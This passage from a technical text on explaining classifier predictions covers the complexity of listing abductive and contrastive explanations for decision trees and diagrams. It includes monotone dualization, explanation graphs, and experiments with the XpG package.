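| 1 | none | fails | CXp $\{x_2, y_2\}$ | fix $x_2$ or $y_2$ |
| 2 | $x_2$ | fails | CXp $\{x_1, y_1\}$ | fix $x_1$ or $y_1$ |
| 3 | $x_1, x_2$ | passes | AXp $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | free $x_1$ or $x_2$ |
| 4 | $x_1, y_1, y_2$ | passes | AXp $\{y_1, y_2\}$ | free $y_1$ or $y_2$ |
| 5 | $x_1, y_2$ | passes | AXp $\{x_1, y_2\}$ | free $x_1$ or $y_2$ |
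| 6 | $y_1, x_2$ | passes | AXp $\{y_1, x_2\}$ | free $y_1$ or $x_2$ |
| 7 | no split is possible | | | stop |

The six explanations take seven solver calls, one for each explanation and one to establish that nothing is left.

The algorithm never lists an explanation twice, because a split that satisfies the conditions never fixes all of a listed AXp or frees all of a listed CXp. It also finds every explanation. If an AXp $\mathcal{X}$ is not yet listed, the split that fixes exactly the features in $\mathcal{X}$ satisfies every condition. It fixes no other AXp completely, since $\mathcal{X}$ is minimal, and it frees no CXp completely, since $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient. The solver therefore cannot yet report that no split exists. The same argument works for CXps.

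On a decision graph, the checks are fast and only the solver call can be slow. Huang and colleagues found the algorithm efficient on small trees and diagrams. But the formula grows by one condition per explanation, and a full run on the k-pair tree with $k = 20$ takes 1,048,597 solver calls.

The algorithm lists both kinds of explanation, so it can take a very long time even when there are few explanations of one kind. For example, suppose a classifier has 20 pairs of features and returns A if both features of at least one pair are 1. An OBDD with 42 nodes computes it. For the instance where every feature is 1, the AXps are the 20 pairs. There are 1,048,576 CXps, because changing the class means setting one feature of every pair to 0. The algorithm may find all 20 AXps early, but it cannot stop until it has also listed every CXp.

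### Monotone dualization

For decision trees, this last difficulty doesn't arise, because one can list all CXps in polynomial time. What remains is to find all minimal hitting sets of a known collection of sets, a problem called *monotone dualization*. The name comes from logic, where the same task is to multiply out a formula without negations. For the two-pair tree, the CXps give the formula on the left and the AXps the one on the right:

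$$(x_1 \vee y_1) \wedge (x_2 \vee y_2) \;=\; (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge y_2) \vee (y_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (y_1 \wedge y_2) .$$

Since the right-hand side can be exponentially longer than the left, the sensible question is whether an algorithm can run in output-polynomial time.

The obvious method, Berge multiplication, processes one set at a time and keeps the minimal hitting sets of the sets it has seen so far. These intermediate lists can be far longer than the final one. Suppose a prediction has 40 features and every pair of them is a CXp. The AXps are the 40 sets that leave out a single feature. If the method starts with 20 disjoint pairs, it builds a list of 1,048,576 hitting sets, which the remaining 760 pairs then reduce to 40. A better order avoids the problem in this example. But in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality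 Testing*, Elbassioni (2026) constructs collections for which every order produces intermediate lists whose size is not bounded by any polynomial in the combined size of input and output.

The best known general method for dualization uses either of two algorithms that Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996. Each tests whether a list of minimal hitting sets for a given collection of sets is complete. If it isn't, the search version of the test returns a missing one. Running it once for each minimal hitting set, and once more to confirm that the list is complete, solves dualization. The MARCO-style algorithm uses a SAT solver for the same check in every round, so a Fredman–Khachiyan test could replace the solver.

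Their simpler algorithm picks a feature $v$ and splits the question into two smaller ones:

- If $v$ is fixed, it hits every CXp that contains it, so those CXps drop out, and the AXps that contain $v$ need only their other features.
- If $v$ is free, it no longer helps to hit anything, so the algorithm deletes it from the CXps and drops every AXp that contains it.

After removing redundant sets, the algorithm repeats this on both parts, and the original list is complete exactly when both smaller lists are.

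The choice of $v$ keeps the number of steps down. Let $N$ be the combined number of CXps and listed AXps, and suppose a coin toss decides whether each feature is fixed or free. A CXp with $r$ features is entirely free with probability $2^{-r}$, and an AXp with $r$ features is entirely fixed with the same probability. If every set had more than $\log_2 N$ features, these probabilities would add up to less than 1. Some split into fixed and free features would then leave no CXp entirely free and no listed AXp entirely fixed, so an AXp would be missing from the list. If the list is complete, at least one CXp or AXp therefore has at most $\log_2 N$ features. Every set of the other kind shares a feature with it, so one of its features occurs in at least a $1/\log_2 N$ share of those sets. Choosing this feature as $v$ removes all the sets of that kind that contain it in one of the two branches.

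If $N$ is now the total input size, this algorithm takes at most $N^{O(\log^2 N)}$ steps, and the more complicated one takes $N^{O(\log N / \log\log N)}$. These bounds are *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows slowly with the input size. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent in the second bound is about 4.6 when $N$ is a million and 7.5 when $N$ is a trillion.

Implementations of both algorithms run much faster than these bounds, which raised hopes that a better analysis would give polynomial bounds. Elbassioni rules this out for the algorithms as published. On suitable inputs, the simpler one makes at least $N^{\Omega(\log N)}$ recursive calls and the other at least $N^{\Omega(\sqrt{\log N / \log\log N})}$, whichever features they branch on. Both bounds count repeated calls separately. The bound for the simpler algorithm also holds for a wider class of algorithms that split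 on one feature at a time until only simple cases remain, but neither bound covers every algorithm for the problem.

### All prime implicants or the AXps of one instance

De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, compare two tasks for decision-DNNF circuits: listing the AXps of one instance, and listing all prime implicants of the function, that is, every minimal combination of feature values that guarantees a given class. The second task looks larger, because the AXps of an instance are only the prime implicants that agree with its values. Class A of the two-pair tree, for example, has five prime implicants. Four are the AXps of the all-ones instance, and the fifth, $x_1 = 0$ with $y_1 = 1$, applies only to other inputs. A *decision-DNNF circuit* consists of decision nodes, which test a yes/no feature, and "and" nodes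 whose branches share no features. OBDDs and decision trees over yes/no features are special cases.

De Colnet and Marquis show that one can list all prime implicants in *incremental polynomial time*, meaning that listing the first $t$ takes time polynomial in $t$ and the size of the circuit. Unlike with polynomial delay, the wait for the next one may grow as the list gets longer.

The basic method works from the bottom of the circuit to the top. At an "and" node, each prime implicant combines one from each branch. At a decision node for $x$, there are two sources:

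- A prime implicant of one branch, together with the value of $x$ that leads there, is a prime implicant of the node, unless it also guarantees the class in the other branch.
- The minimal combinations that guarantee the class in both branches are prime implicants that don't mention $x$.

The method is output-polynomial because a node never has fewer prime implicants than any of its branches. No intermediate list is therefore longer than the final one, and the blow-up of Berge multiplication cannot happen. To produce the prime implicants one by one, de Colnet and Marquis work from the root down instead. Their algorithm treats the current list as complete and computes the list that each branch would then need to have. When it reaches a node whose computed list is wrong, it takes a prime implicant missing from that list and extends it back up to the root.

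When listing the AXps of a single instance, a node can have fewer AXps than one of its branches. De Colnet and Marquis give an example in which a node has one AXp and the branch that the instance doesn't enter has two. The gap can be exponential. Let the root test a new feature $z$, with $z = 0$ leading to the k-pair tree and $z = 1$ leading to a chain of tests that gives class A only if $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are all 1. For the all-ones instance, every AXp must contain all of $x_1, \dots, x_k$, because changing any one of them leads to B in the chain. These features also guarantee class A in the k-pair tree, so $\{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$ is the only AXp. With $k = 20$, the tree has 123 nodes, and working from the bottom up would require listing 1,048,576 AXps for one branch to get a single AXp at the root. Listing all prime implicants and keeping those that agree with the instance is no better, since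 there are at least as many of them.

This tree is easy to handle in another way, because its CXps are the single features $x_1$ to $x_k$, which have only one minimal hitting set. However, De Colnet and Marquis prove that a method that is fast for every tree would also solve monotone dualization. Given any collection of non-empty sets of features, we can build a classifier that gives class B to one input for each set $S$, the input that is 0 on the features in $S$ and 1 on all others. It gives class A to every other input, including the all-ones instance. Fixing a set of features at 1 guarantees class A if it rules out every B input, and it rules out the input for $S$ exactly when the set contains a feature from $S$. The AXps for the all-ones instance are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the collection.

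A decision tree for this classifier needs only one path for each B input, with A leaves branching off along the way, so its size is polynomial. An output-polynomial algorithm for listing the AXps of a decision-tree prediction would therefore also solve dualization in output-polynomial time. Conversely, Huang and colleagues list the CXps of a tree and then dualize them to get the AXps, which takes quasi-polynomial time in the combined size of input and output. For decision trees, listing the AXps is therefore as hard as monotone dualization, up to polynomial factors.

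### A conditional answer to the open question

When de Colnet and Marquis wrote, whether dualization has an output-polynomial algorithm was a long-standing open question, so their result was evidence of difficulty but not a proof. An October 2026 preprint, *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026), shows that no such algorithm exists if the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) is true. ETH is the hypothesis that 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas in which every condition involves at most three variables, takes time exponential in the number of variables to solve in the worst case. It is a common assumption, but a stronger one than P ≠ NP.

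Their proof turns a 3SAT formula into a collection of sets and a list of some of its minimal hitting sets, such that the list is incomplete exactly when the formula is satisfiable. They divide the variables into $k$ blocks and create one element for every assignment of truth values to the variables in a block. Picking one element from each block gives a complete assignment. For each block, the collection contains the set of its elements, so every hitting set includes at least one of them. For each condition of the formula, the collection also contains the set of elements that make the condition true. A satisfying assignment is then a hitting set with $k$ elements.

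Other minimal hitting sets may contain two elements from the same block, and such sets don't correspond to any assignment. Kobayashi and colleagues replace each set with many enlarged copies, designed so that any minimal hitting set with two elements from the same block has at most $2t$ elements, where $2t < k$. They put all minimal hitting sets with at most $2t$ elements on the list in advance, so any minimal hitting set missing from the list must correspond to a satisfying assignment.

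The sets and the list together have size $2^{O(n^{2/3} (\log n)^{1/3})}$, which is far below $2^n$ for large $n$. A polynomial-time test for completeness would therefore solve 3SAT faster than ETH allows. More precisely, ETH rules out any running time of the form $N^{o(\sqrt{\log N / \log\log N})}$. The Fredman–Khachiyan bound has the exponent $\log N / \log\log N$ without the square root, so ETH does not rule out a faster quasi-polynomial algorithm here.

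Together with the reduction of de Colnet and Marquis, the result implies that if ETH holds, no algorithm can list the AXps of every decision-tree prediction in output-polynomial time. Listing them with polynomial delay is then also impossible, since that requirement is stricter. This makes listing AXps harder for decision trees than for naive Bayes classifiers, whose AXps can be listed with polynomial delay.

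These lower bounds are for the worst case, and several kinds of collections are easier. Kobayashi and colleagues cite output-polynomial algorithms for collections whose sets have at most a fixed number of elements, and polynomial-delay algorithms for collections in which each element occurs in at most a fixed number of sets. The k-pair tree belongs to both groups. Any family of trees with a fixed maximum depth belongs to the first, because a CXp contains only features tested on a single path.

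The trees that Audemard and colleagues learned also have small CXps. In the twelve data sets for which they report detailed results, the median CXp has between two and four features and the largest has 16. For trees like these, the length of the list is probably a greater obstacle than finding the next AXp.

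## Explanation graphs

For a decision graph, the sufficiency check tests whether an input with the fixed values can reach a leaf of another class. The details differ between models. A tree may compare income with several thresholds, a diagram may send three values of a feature along one edge, and the leaves may have ten different classes. Huang and colleagues remove these differences by translating the graph, for one instance at a time, into an *explanation graph* (XpG), whose edges and leaves are each labelled 0 or 1. The same short program can then explain trees, diagrams and other decision graphs.

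### The construction

The construction starts from a decision graph with a single root and no cycles. Huang and colleagues make two assumptions:

1. The edges out of a node divide up, without overlap, exactly those values of the feature that can still occur there.
2. Every path from the root to a leaf is consistent, which means that at least one input passes all the tests along it.

It follows that every input reaches exactly one leaf and that every leaf has at least one input that reaches it.

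For an instance $(\mathbf{v}, c)$, the XpG has the same nodes and edges as the decision graph but different labels. A leaf is labeled 1 if its class is $c$, and 0 otherwise. An edge out of a node that tests feature $i$ is labeled 1 if its set of values contains $v_i$, and 0 otherwise. All nodes that test feature $i$ share the same variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the feature is fixed and 0 if it is free. The instance's path follows the edges labeled 1 from the root to a leaf labeled 1.

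Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that predicts whether a customer will buy a tablet, a laptop or nothing. The customer in question is over 40, has a low income and a poor credit rating, and is a student. The tree predicts a tablet. (Its top age group starts at exactly 40.)

| Tests along the path | Edge labels | Class | Leaf label |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a student; 40 or over | 0, 1 | tablet | 1 |
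| not a student; under 40; low or medium income | 0, 0, 1 | nothing | 0 |
| not a student; under 40; high income; 30 to 39 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | laptop | 0 |
| not a student; under 40; high income; under 30 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |
| student; excellent credit | 1, 0 | laptop | 0 |
| student; poor or fair credit; under 30, or 40 and over | 1, 1, 1 | tablet | 1 |
| student; poor or fair credit; 30 to 39; high income | 1, 1, 0, 0 | tablet | 1 |
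| student; poor or fair credit; 30 to 39; low or medium income | 1, 1, 0, 1 | laptop | 0 |

The labels no longer show that age has three possible values, and the graph would look the same if age were a number and the tests were ranges. "Laptop" and "nothing" now have the same label, because all that matters for a sufficiency check is that neither is "tablet". All tests of age share one variable, whatever their thresholds, so two explanations can't differ only in a threshold, as they may when a tree turns a numeric feature into many yes/no features.

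The XpG doesn't contain enough information for the customer to know what to change. It shows that a different credit rating could change the prediction, but not which rating, or what the new prediction would be. Finding that out requires the original labels on the path to the leaf, which here are "excellent credit" and "laptop".

### Active nodes and the evaluation function

Once the values of the variables $\mathbf{s} = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$ are set, some nodes of the XpG are *active*. The root always is. Any other node $r$ is active if it has an active parent $p$ and either the edge from $p$ to $r$ has label 1 or the feature tested at $p$ is free. With $\varepsilon(\mathbf{s}, r) = 1$ for an active node, $\alpha(p, r)$ for the label of the edge and $f(p)$ for the feature tested at $p$, this is

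$$\varepsilon(\mathbf{s}, r) \;=\; \bigvee_{p \to r} \varepsilon(\mathbf{s}, p) \wedge \big(\alpha(p, r) \vee \neg s_{f(p)}\big) .$$

The *evaluation function* $\sigma$ returns 1 if no leaf with label 0 (a *0-leaf*, for short) is active:

$$\sigma(\mathbf{s}) \;=\; \bigwedge_{t \text{ a 0-leaf}} \neg\, \varepsilon(\mathbf{s}, t) .$$

In the tablet example, freeing the credit rating activates the laptop leaf for students with excellent credit, and freeing age activates the last leaf in the table. The other three 0-leaves become active only if age and student status are both free, so they add no further condition. The function is therefore $\sigma = s_{\text{age}} \wedge s_{\text{credit}}$, and the only AXp consists of age and credit rating. It omits student status, even though the customer's path tests it.

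For the all-ones instance of the two-pair tree, the node that tests $y_1$ is active if $x_1$ is free, and the B leaf below it is active if $y_1$ is free as well. The node that tests $x_2$ is always active, since the edge to it has label 1. The B leaf further down is active if $x_2$ and $y_2$ are both free. Writing the variables by the names of their features gives

$$\sigma \;=\; (x_1 \vee y_1) \wedge (x_2 \vee y_2) .$$

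In a tree, each node has only one parent, so the "or" in the definition of $\varepsilon$ is unnecessary. It matters when a node has several parents, as in a diagram from *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2022). In this example, a firm accepts applicants who are young and went to a top university, who went to a top university and have work experience, or who have work experience and are male. The diagram first tests the university, then youth for applicants from top universities and sex for the others. Both of these later tests have an edge to the same test of work experience.

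Ella is young and has work experience, but she is a woman and did not go to a top university, so the classifier rejects her. The test of work experience is active if her sex is free, or if her university and her youth are both free. Since she has experience, the edge from this test to "accept" has label 1, so "accept" is active whenever the test is. Because she is young, "accept" is also active if only her university is free. The function is therefore $s_{\text{university}} \wedge s_{\text{sex}}$, so every set of features that is sufficient to explain her rejection includes her sex.

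### Why the explanations are those of the original model

The evaluation function is monotone. Freeing a feature lets activity pass along all the edges out of the nodes that test it and blocks no edges. Active nodes therefore stay active, and $\sigma$ can only change from 1 to 0.

The remaining step is to show that $\sigma(\mathbf{s}) = 1$ exactly when the set $\mathcal{X}$ of features with $s_i = 1$ passes the sufficiency check on the original model. Huang and colleagues sketch the argument, and the full version has two parts.

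Suppose first that $\mathcal{X}$ fails the check. Then some input agrees with the instance on $\mathcal{X}$ but gets another class, so its path ends at a 0-leaf. At each node on this path, the tested feature is either free or fixed. If it is fixed, the input has the same value as the instance, so the edge it follows has label 1. In both cases the next node is active, so the 0-leaf is active and $\sigma(\mathbf{s}) = 0$.

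Now suppose that $\sigma(\mathbf{s}) = 0$. Then a path leads from the root to a 0-leaf, and each of its edges either has label 1 or belongs to a test of a free feature. An input that follows this path can be put together feature by feature:

- Each fixed feature takes its value from the instance, which passes every test of that feature on the path because those edges have label 1.
- Each free feature that the path tests takes some value that passes all of those tests, and such a value exists because the path is consistent.
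- Features that the path never tests can have any value.

This input agrees with the instance on $\mathcal{X}$ and gets another class, so $\mathcal{X}$ fails the check.

The AXps are therefore the minimal sets of fixed features for which $\sigma = 1$, and the CXps are the minimal sets of free features for which $\sigma = 0$. In effect, the XpG is a classifier with binary features, and the instance to explain always has every feature equal to 1. Any method for finding minimal sets with a monotone property, such as deletion or QuickXplain, applies to it.

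### The check as a graph search

To compute $\sigma$, a program searches the graph from the root. It follows every edge from a node that tests a free feature, but only the edge labelled 1, if there is one, from a node that tests a fixed feature. If the search reaches a 0-leaf, it stops and the set fails the check. Otherwise, the set passes.

The search takes time linear in the number of nodes and edges, $|V| + |E|$, as long as it marks the nodes it has visited. Huang and colleagues' pseudocode omits this marking. The omission makes no difference on a tree, because only one path leads to each node. But on a diagram with $n$ levels of shared nodes, a search without marking could follow $2^n$ paths through the same few nodes.

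Deletion on the two-pair tree with the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ now runs as follows:

| Free features during the check | Routes the search finds | 0-leaf? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_1 \to y_1 \to$ A; $x_1 \to x_2 \to$ A | no | leave $x_1$ free |
| $x_1, y_1$ | $x_1 \to y_1 \to$ B | yes | fix $y_1$ again |
| $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1 \to y_1 \to$ A; $x_1 \to x_2 \to$ A; $x_1 \to x_2 \to y_2 \to$ A | no | leave $x_2$ free |
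| $x_1, x_2, y_2$ | $x_1 \to x_2 \to y_2 \to$ B | yes | fix $y_2$ again |

The result is $\{y_1, y_2\}$, which makes each bracket of $\sigma$ true with one variable.

Finding an AXp for $m$ features takes $m$ searches, or $O(m(|V| + |E|))$ steps. The same bound holds for a CXp, and building the XpG takes one pass over the edges. Huang and colleagues found the most AXps for a tree with 113 nodes and 112 edges, built from a bank's marketing data with 19 features. Finding one AXp for that tree takes at most 19 searches of 225 nodes and edges each, or 4,275 steps.

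Starting deletion from a smaller set saves more searches. The features on the instance's path are always sufficient, so a tree of depth six needs at most six searches. However, deletion then finds only AXps within that path, so on the two-pair tree it finds $\{x_1, x_2\}$ but never $\{y_1, y_2\}$. For a CXp, one can choose any 0-leaf and start with the features whose edges on the path to it have label 0.

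### What happens if some paths are impossible

Path consistency makes repeated tests harmless. The tablet tree tests age twice for non-students with a high income, first whether it is under 40 and then whether it is under 30. If age is fixed, the search follows an edge at each test only if the edge has label 1, so the instance's age satisfies both edges. If age is free, the search follows both edges without comparing them, and path consistency ensures that some age satisfies both. The search therefore never has to track which values earlier tests allowed.

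Without this assumption, the second half of the proof fails. Take a tree over two yes/no features, $x$ and $y$, whose root tests $x$. Both edges lead to a test of $y$, and $y = 0$ always gives B. If $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, the class is A. If $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, the tree tests $x$ again and gives A for 0 and B for 1. No input can reach that last B leaf, because $x$ would have to be both 0 and 1. The class is therefore A exactly when $y = 1$, and for the instance $x = y = 1$ the only AXp and the only CXp is $\{y\}$.

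The search reaches the leaf even though no input can. With $x$ free and $y$ fixed, it goes from $x = 0$ through $y = 1$ to the second test of $x$, and from there to B. Deletion therefore keeps $x$ and returns $\{x, y\}$, which guarantees the prediction but is not minimal. The CXp loop does worse if it tries to fix $y$ first, because it then returns $\{x\}$, although changing $x$ alone never changes the class.

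Ordered diagrams always satisfy the assumption because they test each feature at most once on any path, but trees may not satisfy it. Huang and colleagues point to a published tree for sorting medical patients that contains an inconsistent path, and to a textbook tree in which some inputs reach no leaf. A program can easily repair inconsistent paths in a tree by walking down from the root, recording which values of each feature are still possible, and deleting every edge that no input can take.

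Graphs with shared nodes are harder to repair. Suppose one path reaches a node with $x = 0$, another reaches it with $x = 1$, and the node tests $x$ again. Each of the node's outgoing edges can be followed after only one of these paths, but deleting either edge would leave some inputs without a path through the graph. Copying the node for each path would solve this, but could make the graph exponentially larger.

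Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method avoids this problem in general. A *branching program* is a decision graph over yes/no features that may test a feature repeatedly, and its paths need not be consistent. We can turn any 3SAT formula into a branching program with at most three tests per condition. The program takes the conditions in order and tests the variables of each one in turn. As soon as a variable makes the condition true, the program moves on to the next condition. If none does, it returns A. It returns B after the last condition is met, so an input receives B exactly when it satisfies the formula.

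As with propositional formulas, evaluating the program on one input and then checking whether the empty set is sufficient decides whether the formula is satisfiable. For branching programs, it is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a set is insufficient and coNP-hard to decide whether it is sufficient. A graph search does not help, because it can go through one condition with $x = 1$ and the next with $x = 0$, so it always finds a path to B.

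Limiting the number of repetitions doesn't remove the difficulty. 3SAT remains NP-complete when each variable occurs at most three times, so three tests of a feature per path are enough for the proof. *Some Results on the Circuit Complexity of Bounded Width Circuits* (2018) cites a satisfiability algorithm for deterministic and nondeterministic branching programs that test each of $n$ variables at most $k$ times per path. Its running time is $2^{(1 - 4^{-k-1})n}$, apart from a polynomial factor for fixed $k$. For $k = 3$ the exponent is $\tfrac{255}{256}n$, so the algorithm is hardly better than trying all $2^n$ inputs.

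For yes/no features, assuming path consistency is nearly the same as forbidding a path from testing a feature twice. Once a path has settled the value of such a feature, a later test of it can have only one outgoing edge, so the test could be removed.

### Experiments

Huang and colleagues implemented the method in Python as the XpG package and tried it on 45 public datasets. For the 11 datasets with only yes/no features, they learned decision lists (chains of if-then rules) and compiled them into OBDDs. For the other 34, they trained decision trees with a maximum depth of six. They ran the MARCO-style algorithm on a laptop to list every AXp and CXp of each tested instance. For datasets with more than a thousand instances, they tested a random 30% of the instances.

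| Dataset | Model | Features | Nodes | Most AXps | Most CXps | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spect | OBDD | 22 | 284 | 24 | 36 | 0.074 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | OBDD | 10 | 21 | 33 | 33 | 0.022 |
| dbworld-bodies | OBDD | 4,702 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| bank | tree | 19 | 113 | 38 | 21 | 0.032 |
| house-votes-84 | tree | 16 | 49 | 30 | 10 | 0.016 |
| dna | tree | 180 | 61 | 28 | 12 | 0.097 |

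The last three columns give the maximum over all tested instances. The longest time for any instance in the 45 datasets was 0.097 seconds, on the dna data, and the most AXps for any tree prediction was 38, on the bank data. The average number of explanations per instance for the bank data is 18, which the accompanying text wrongly gives as the maximum for any tree instance. A single bank instance can have more than twice as many AXps alone.

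The dna tree is about half the size of the bank tree and has fewer explanations, but its slowest instance took three times as long. This is probably because dna has 180 features and deletion may run a search for each one, even though the tree has only about 30 tests.

The explanations were also short. An average AXp contains 3% of the features on the dna data, or about five features, and 58% on the iris data, or about two of the four flower measurements.

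These models are small. A tree of depth six with two edges per test has at most 127 nodes, and the largest in the experiment has 121. The trees for spam detection and for predicting which customers will leave classify only 75% of the test cases correctly, so in practice one might well prefer a larger model.

Huang and colleagues expect the method to scale to much larger graphs, because extraction takes negligible time and the solver's formula grows only linearly with the number of explanations. The bound on running time supports this expectation for a single explanation. On an average lending-loan tree from Audemard and colleagues' experiments, even a search for every feature requires only about six million steps per AXp, which takes seconds.

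Complete lists are hard to compute because a prediction can have too many explanations. The median prediction of those same loan trees has so many AXps that a formula gaining one condition per AXp would never be finished. Limiting the depth to six does not guarantee a short list, since the complete tree that Audemard and colleagues constructed at that depth has a prediction with millions of AXps. The lists in the experiment were short because of the particular trees that the learning program produced from these datasets.

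### Later uses and extensions

Huang and Marques-Silva reuse the evaluation function for feature membership. They write the definitions of $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ as a propositional formula with one variable per node, so that a SAT solver can search over all sets of fixed features at once. They report that the solver handles large graphs. Their tests include 14 graphs with at least 7,500 nodes each, far more than the 2021 models had, but these graphs come from graph-colouring problems rather than trained classifiers.

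For ordinary trees, the relabeling is convenient but not necessary. Ordyniak and colleagues instead remove the branches that contradict the fixed values and check whether all the remaining leaves have the predicted class. The same procedure works for what they call *global* explanations, sets of feature values that guarantee a class without reference to any instance. An XpG cannot represent these, because its edge labels depend on the instance.

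The zeros and ones are also not enough if an explanation only has to hold with high probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) looks for sets of features that preserve the prediction for at least a share $\delta$ of the matching inputs. For trees, this means counting the matching inputs on each path. A free feature contributes the number of its values that the path allows, and a fixed feature contributes 1 if the instance's value fits the path and 0 if it doesn't. The count for the path is the product of these numbers. The share is the sum of the counts for the paths that end in the predicted class, divided by the sum for all paths.

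In the tablet tree, fixing only the customer's age leaves 18 combinations of the other features, and 15 of them give a tablet, so age alone is enough for $\delta = 0.8$. If student status is fixed too, only six of the remaining nine combinations give a tablet, which is below the threshold. A single pass of deletion relies on the assumption that fixing another feature never makes a sufficient set fail. Because this assumption doesn't hold for probabilistic explanations, a feature that the pass keeps can become removable once later features are free. Repeating the pass until it frees nothing more ensures that no single feature is removable, but a smaller set that leaves out several at once may still reach the threshold.

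## Decision trees

The path that an instance follows through a decision tree can contain many tests that make no difference, although people often treat the tree as its own explanation because anyone can read the path. The usual tree for "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or … or $x_n$" tests the features in order and returns 1 at the first one that is 1. If only $x_n$ is 1, the path has $n$ tests, but the only AXp is $\{x_n\}$.

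No other tree for the same function avoids this. The tree must test every feature of the all-zeros input, because an untested feature might be 1. The other edge from the last of these tests leads to class 1. Inputs that take this edge have gone through $n$ tests, but their only AXp has one feature.

The tablet tree of Huang and colleagues is a more ordinary example. Five of its eight paths contain a test that is redundant for at least some of the customers who follow them. A student aged 30 to 39 with a high income and poor credit gets the answer "tablet" after four tests, but the age test is redundant because every student with that income and credit rating gets the same answer. For a student of the same age with a low income and poor credit, the credit test is redundant.

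The last test on a path is never redundant if another of its edges leads directly to a leaf of a different class, because changing that test's feature alone changes the prediction. Redundant tests therefore tend to be higher up, where a reader looks first. The deletion algorithm removes them by checking each feature on the path once.

### Listing every CXp

In a decision tree, one can find an instance's CXps from the leaves that predict a different class. Each such leaf has a *candidate*, the set of features whose tests the instance fails on the path to the leaf. An input must differ from the instance in all of these features to reach the leaf, and because the path is consistent, changing only these features is enough.

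Every candidate is a weak CXp. Conversely, if changing only the features in a set can change the prediction, some such change leads to a leaf of another class, so the set contains that leaf's candidate. The CXps are therefore the candidates that contain no smaller candidate.

The tablet tree has five leaves of another class for the customer who is over 40 and a student, with a low income and poor credit:

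| Leaf | Candidate | CXp? |
|---|---|---|
| not a student; under 40; low or medium income: nothing | student, age | no |
| not a student; under 40; high income; 30 to 39: laptop | student, age, income | no |
| not a student; under 40; high income; under 30: nothing | student, age, income | no |
| student; excellent credit: laptop | credit | yes |
| student; poor or fair credit; 30 to 39; low or medium income: laptop | age | yes |

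The shop can use the same table for narrower questions. If it wants to know what would make the tree predict "nothing", only the first and third rows matter, and the answer is student status together with age.

A tree never has more CXps than leaves of other classes, and the smallest candidate is a smallest CXp. Supersets can be removed by comparing pairs of candidates. An average lending-loan tree in Audemard and colleagues' experiments has about 1,300 leaves, so this takes fewer than a million comparisons.

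The list of CXps is never much larger than the tree, so dualizing this list gives all AXps in time quasi-polynomial in the size of the tree plus the number of AXps.

### Finding a smallest AXp

Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a smallest AXp of a decision-tree prediction is NP-hard. The tree that de Colnet and Marquis built for dualization gives a short proof. Its AXps are the minimal hitting sets of an arbitrary collection of sets, so finding a smallest AXp means finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard. Ordyniak and colleagues use the same construction with zeros and ones exchanged.

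Approximating a smallest AXp is easier. Since all the CXps are available, a greedy algorithm can repeatedly fix the feature that occurs in the most CXps not yet hit. For $m$ CXps, the result has at most $1 + \ln m$ times as many features as a smallest AXp. This factor is about six for the median lending-loan prediction, which has 157 CXps. In the earlier example with one feature $a$ and 99 features $b_i$, the CXps are the pairs $\{a, b_i\}$. The greedy algorithm picks $a$ first and is done, while deletion in a bad order returns all 99 $b_i$.

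If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that limits on approximation carry over from set cover, which is the hitting set problem in another form. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover within a factor noticeably below $\ln m$.

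In practice, SAT solvers often find the exact answer. Arenas and colleagues write the question "is there an AXp with at most $k$ features?" as a propositional formula. It encodes the rules for active nodes in an explanation graph, using one variable per feature and one per node, and requires that at most $k$ features be fixed. For $n$ features and a tree of size $|T|$, the formula has on the order of $nk + |T|$ variables and clauses, which is small for a modern SAT solver. Audemard and colleagues had already counted the smallest AXps of predictions by trees with thousands of nodes, so NP-hardness is a poor predictor of how hard the problem is on learned trees.

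### Which properties of a tree make the task feasible

Parameterized complexity is the study of which part of the input makes the running time exponential. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in a parameter $k$ if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where the constant $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. A running time such as $n^k$ is also polynomial for each fixed $k$, but it is much worse because the degree of the polynomial grows with $k$.

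The obvious parameter is the size of the explanation. Trying every set of at most $k$ features takes roughly $n^k$ checks. With 100 features, that is about 167,000 sets for $k = 3$ and 19 trillion for $k = 10$. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problem is W[2]-hard, which researchers believe rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm. So the exponent probably has to grow with $k$, even if a user wants only very short explanations. The problem remains W[2]-hard when every path of the tree tests features in the same order.

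The depth of the tree is a better parameter. An AXp must fix at least one feature of each CXp, so an algorithm can search for a smallest AXp by picking a CXp with no fixed feature, trying each of its features in turn, and repeating. In a tree of depth $d$, a CXp has at most $d$ features. A smallest AXp also has at most $d$, since the features on the instance's path are sufficient. The search therefore has at most $d^d$ branches. For depth six, the limit in Huang and colleagues' experiments, that is 46,656, which a laptop can handle easily.

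Another useful parameter is the number $r$ of leaves in the rarer of two classes. An instance in the more common class has at most $r$ CXps. A program can go through the features one by one and store in a table, for each collection of CXps, the fewest features that hit all of them, which takes about $n \cdot 2^r$ steps. The median prediction on the compas data has 13 CXps, so the table has 8,192 entries, but for the median loan prediction it would have $2^{157}$.

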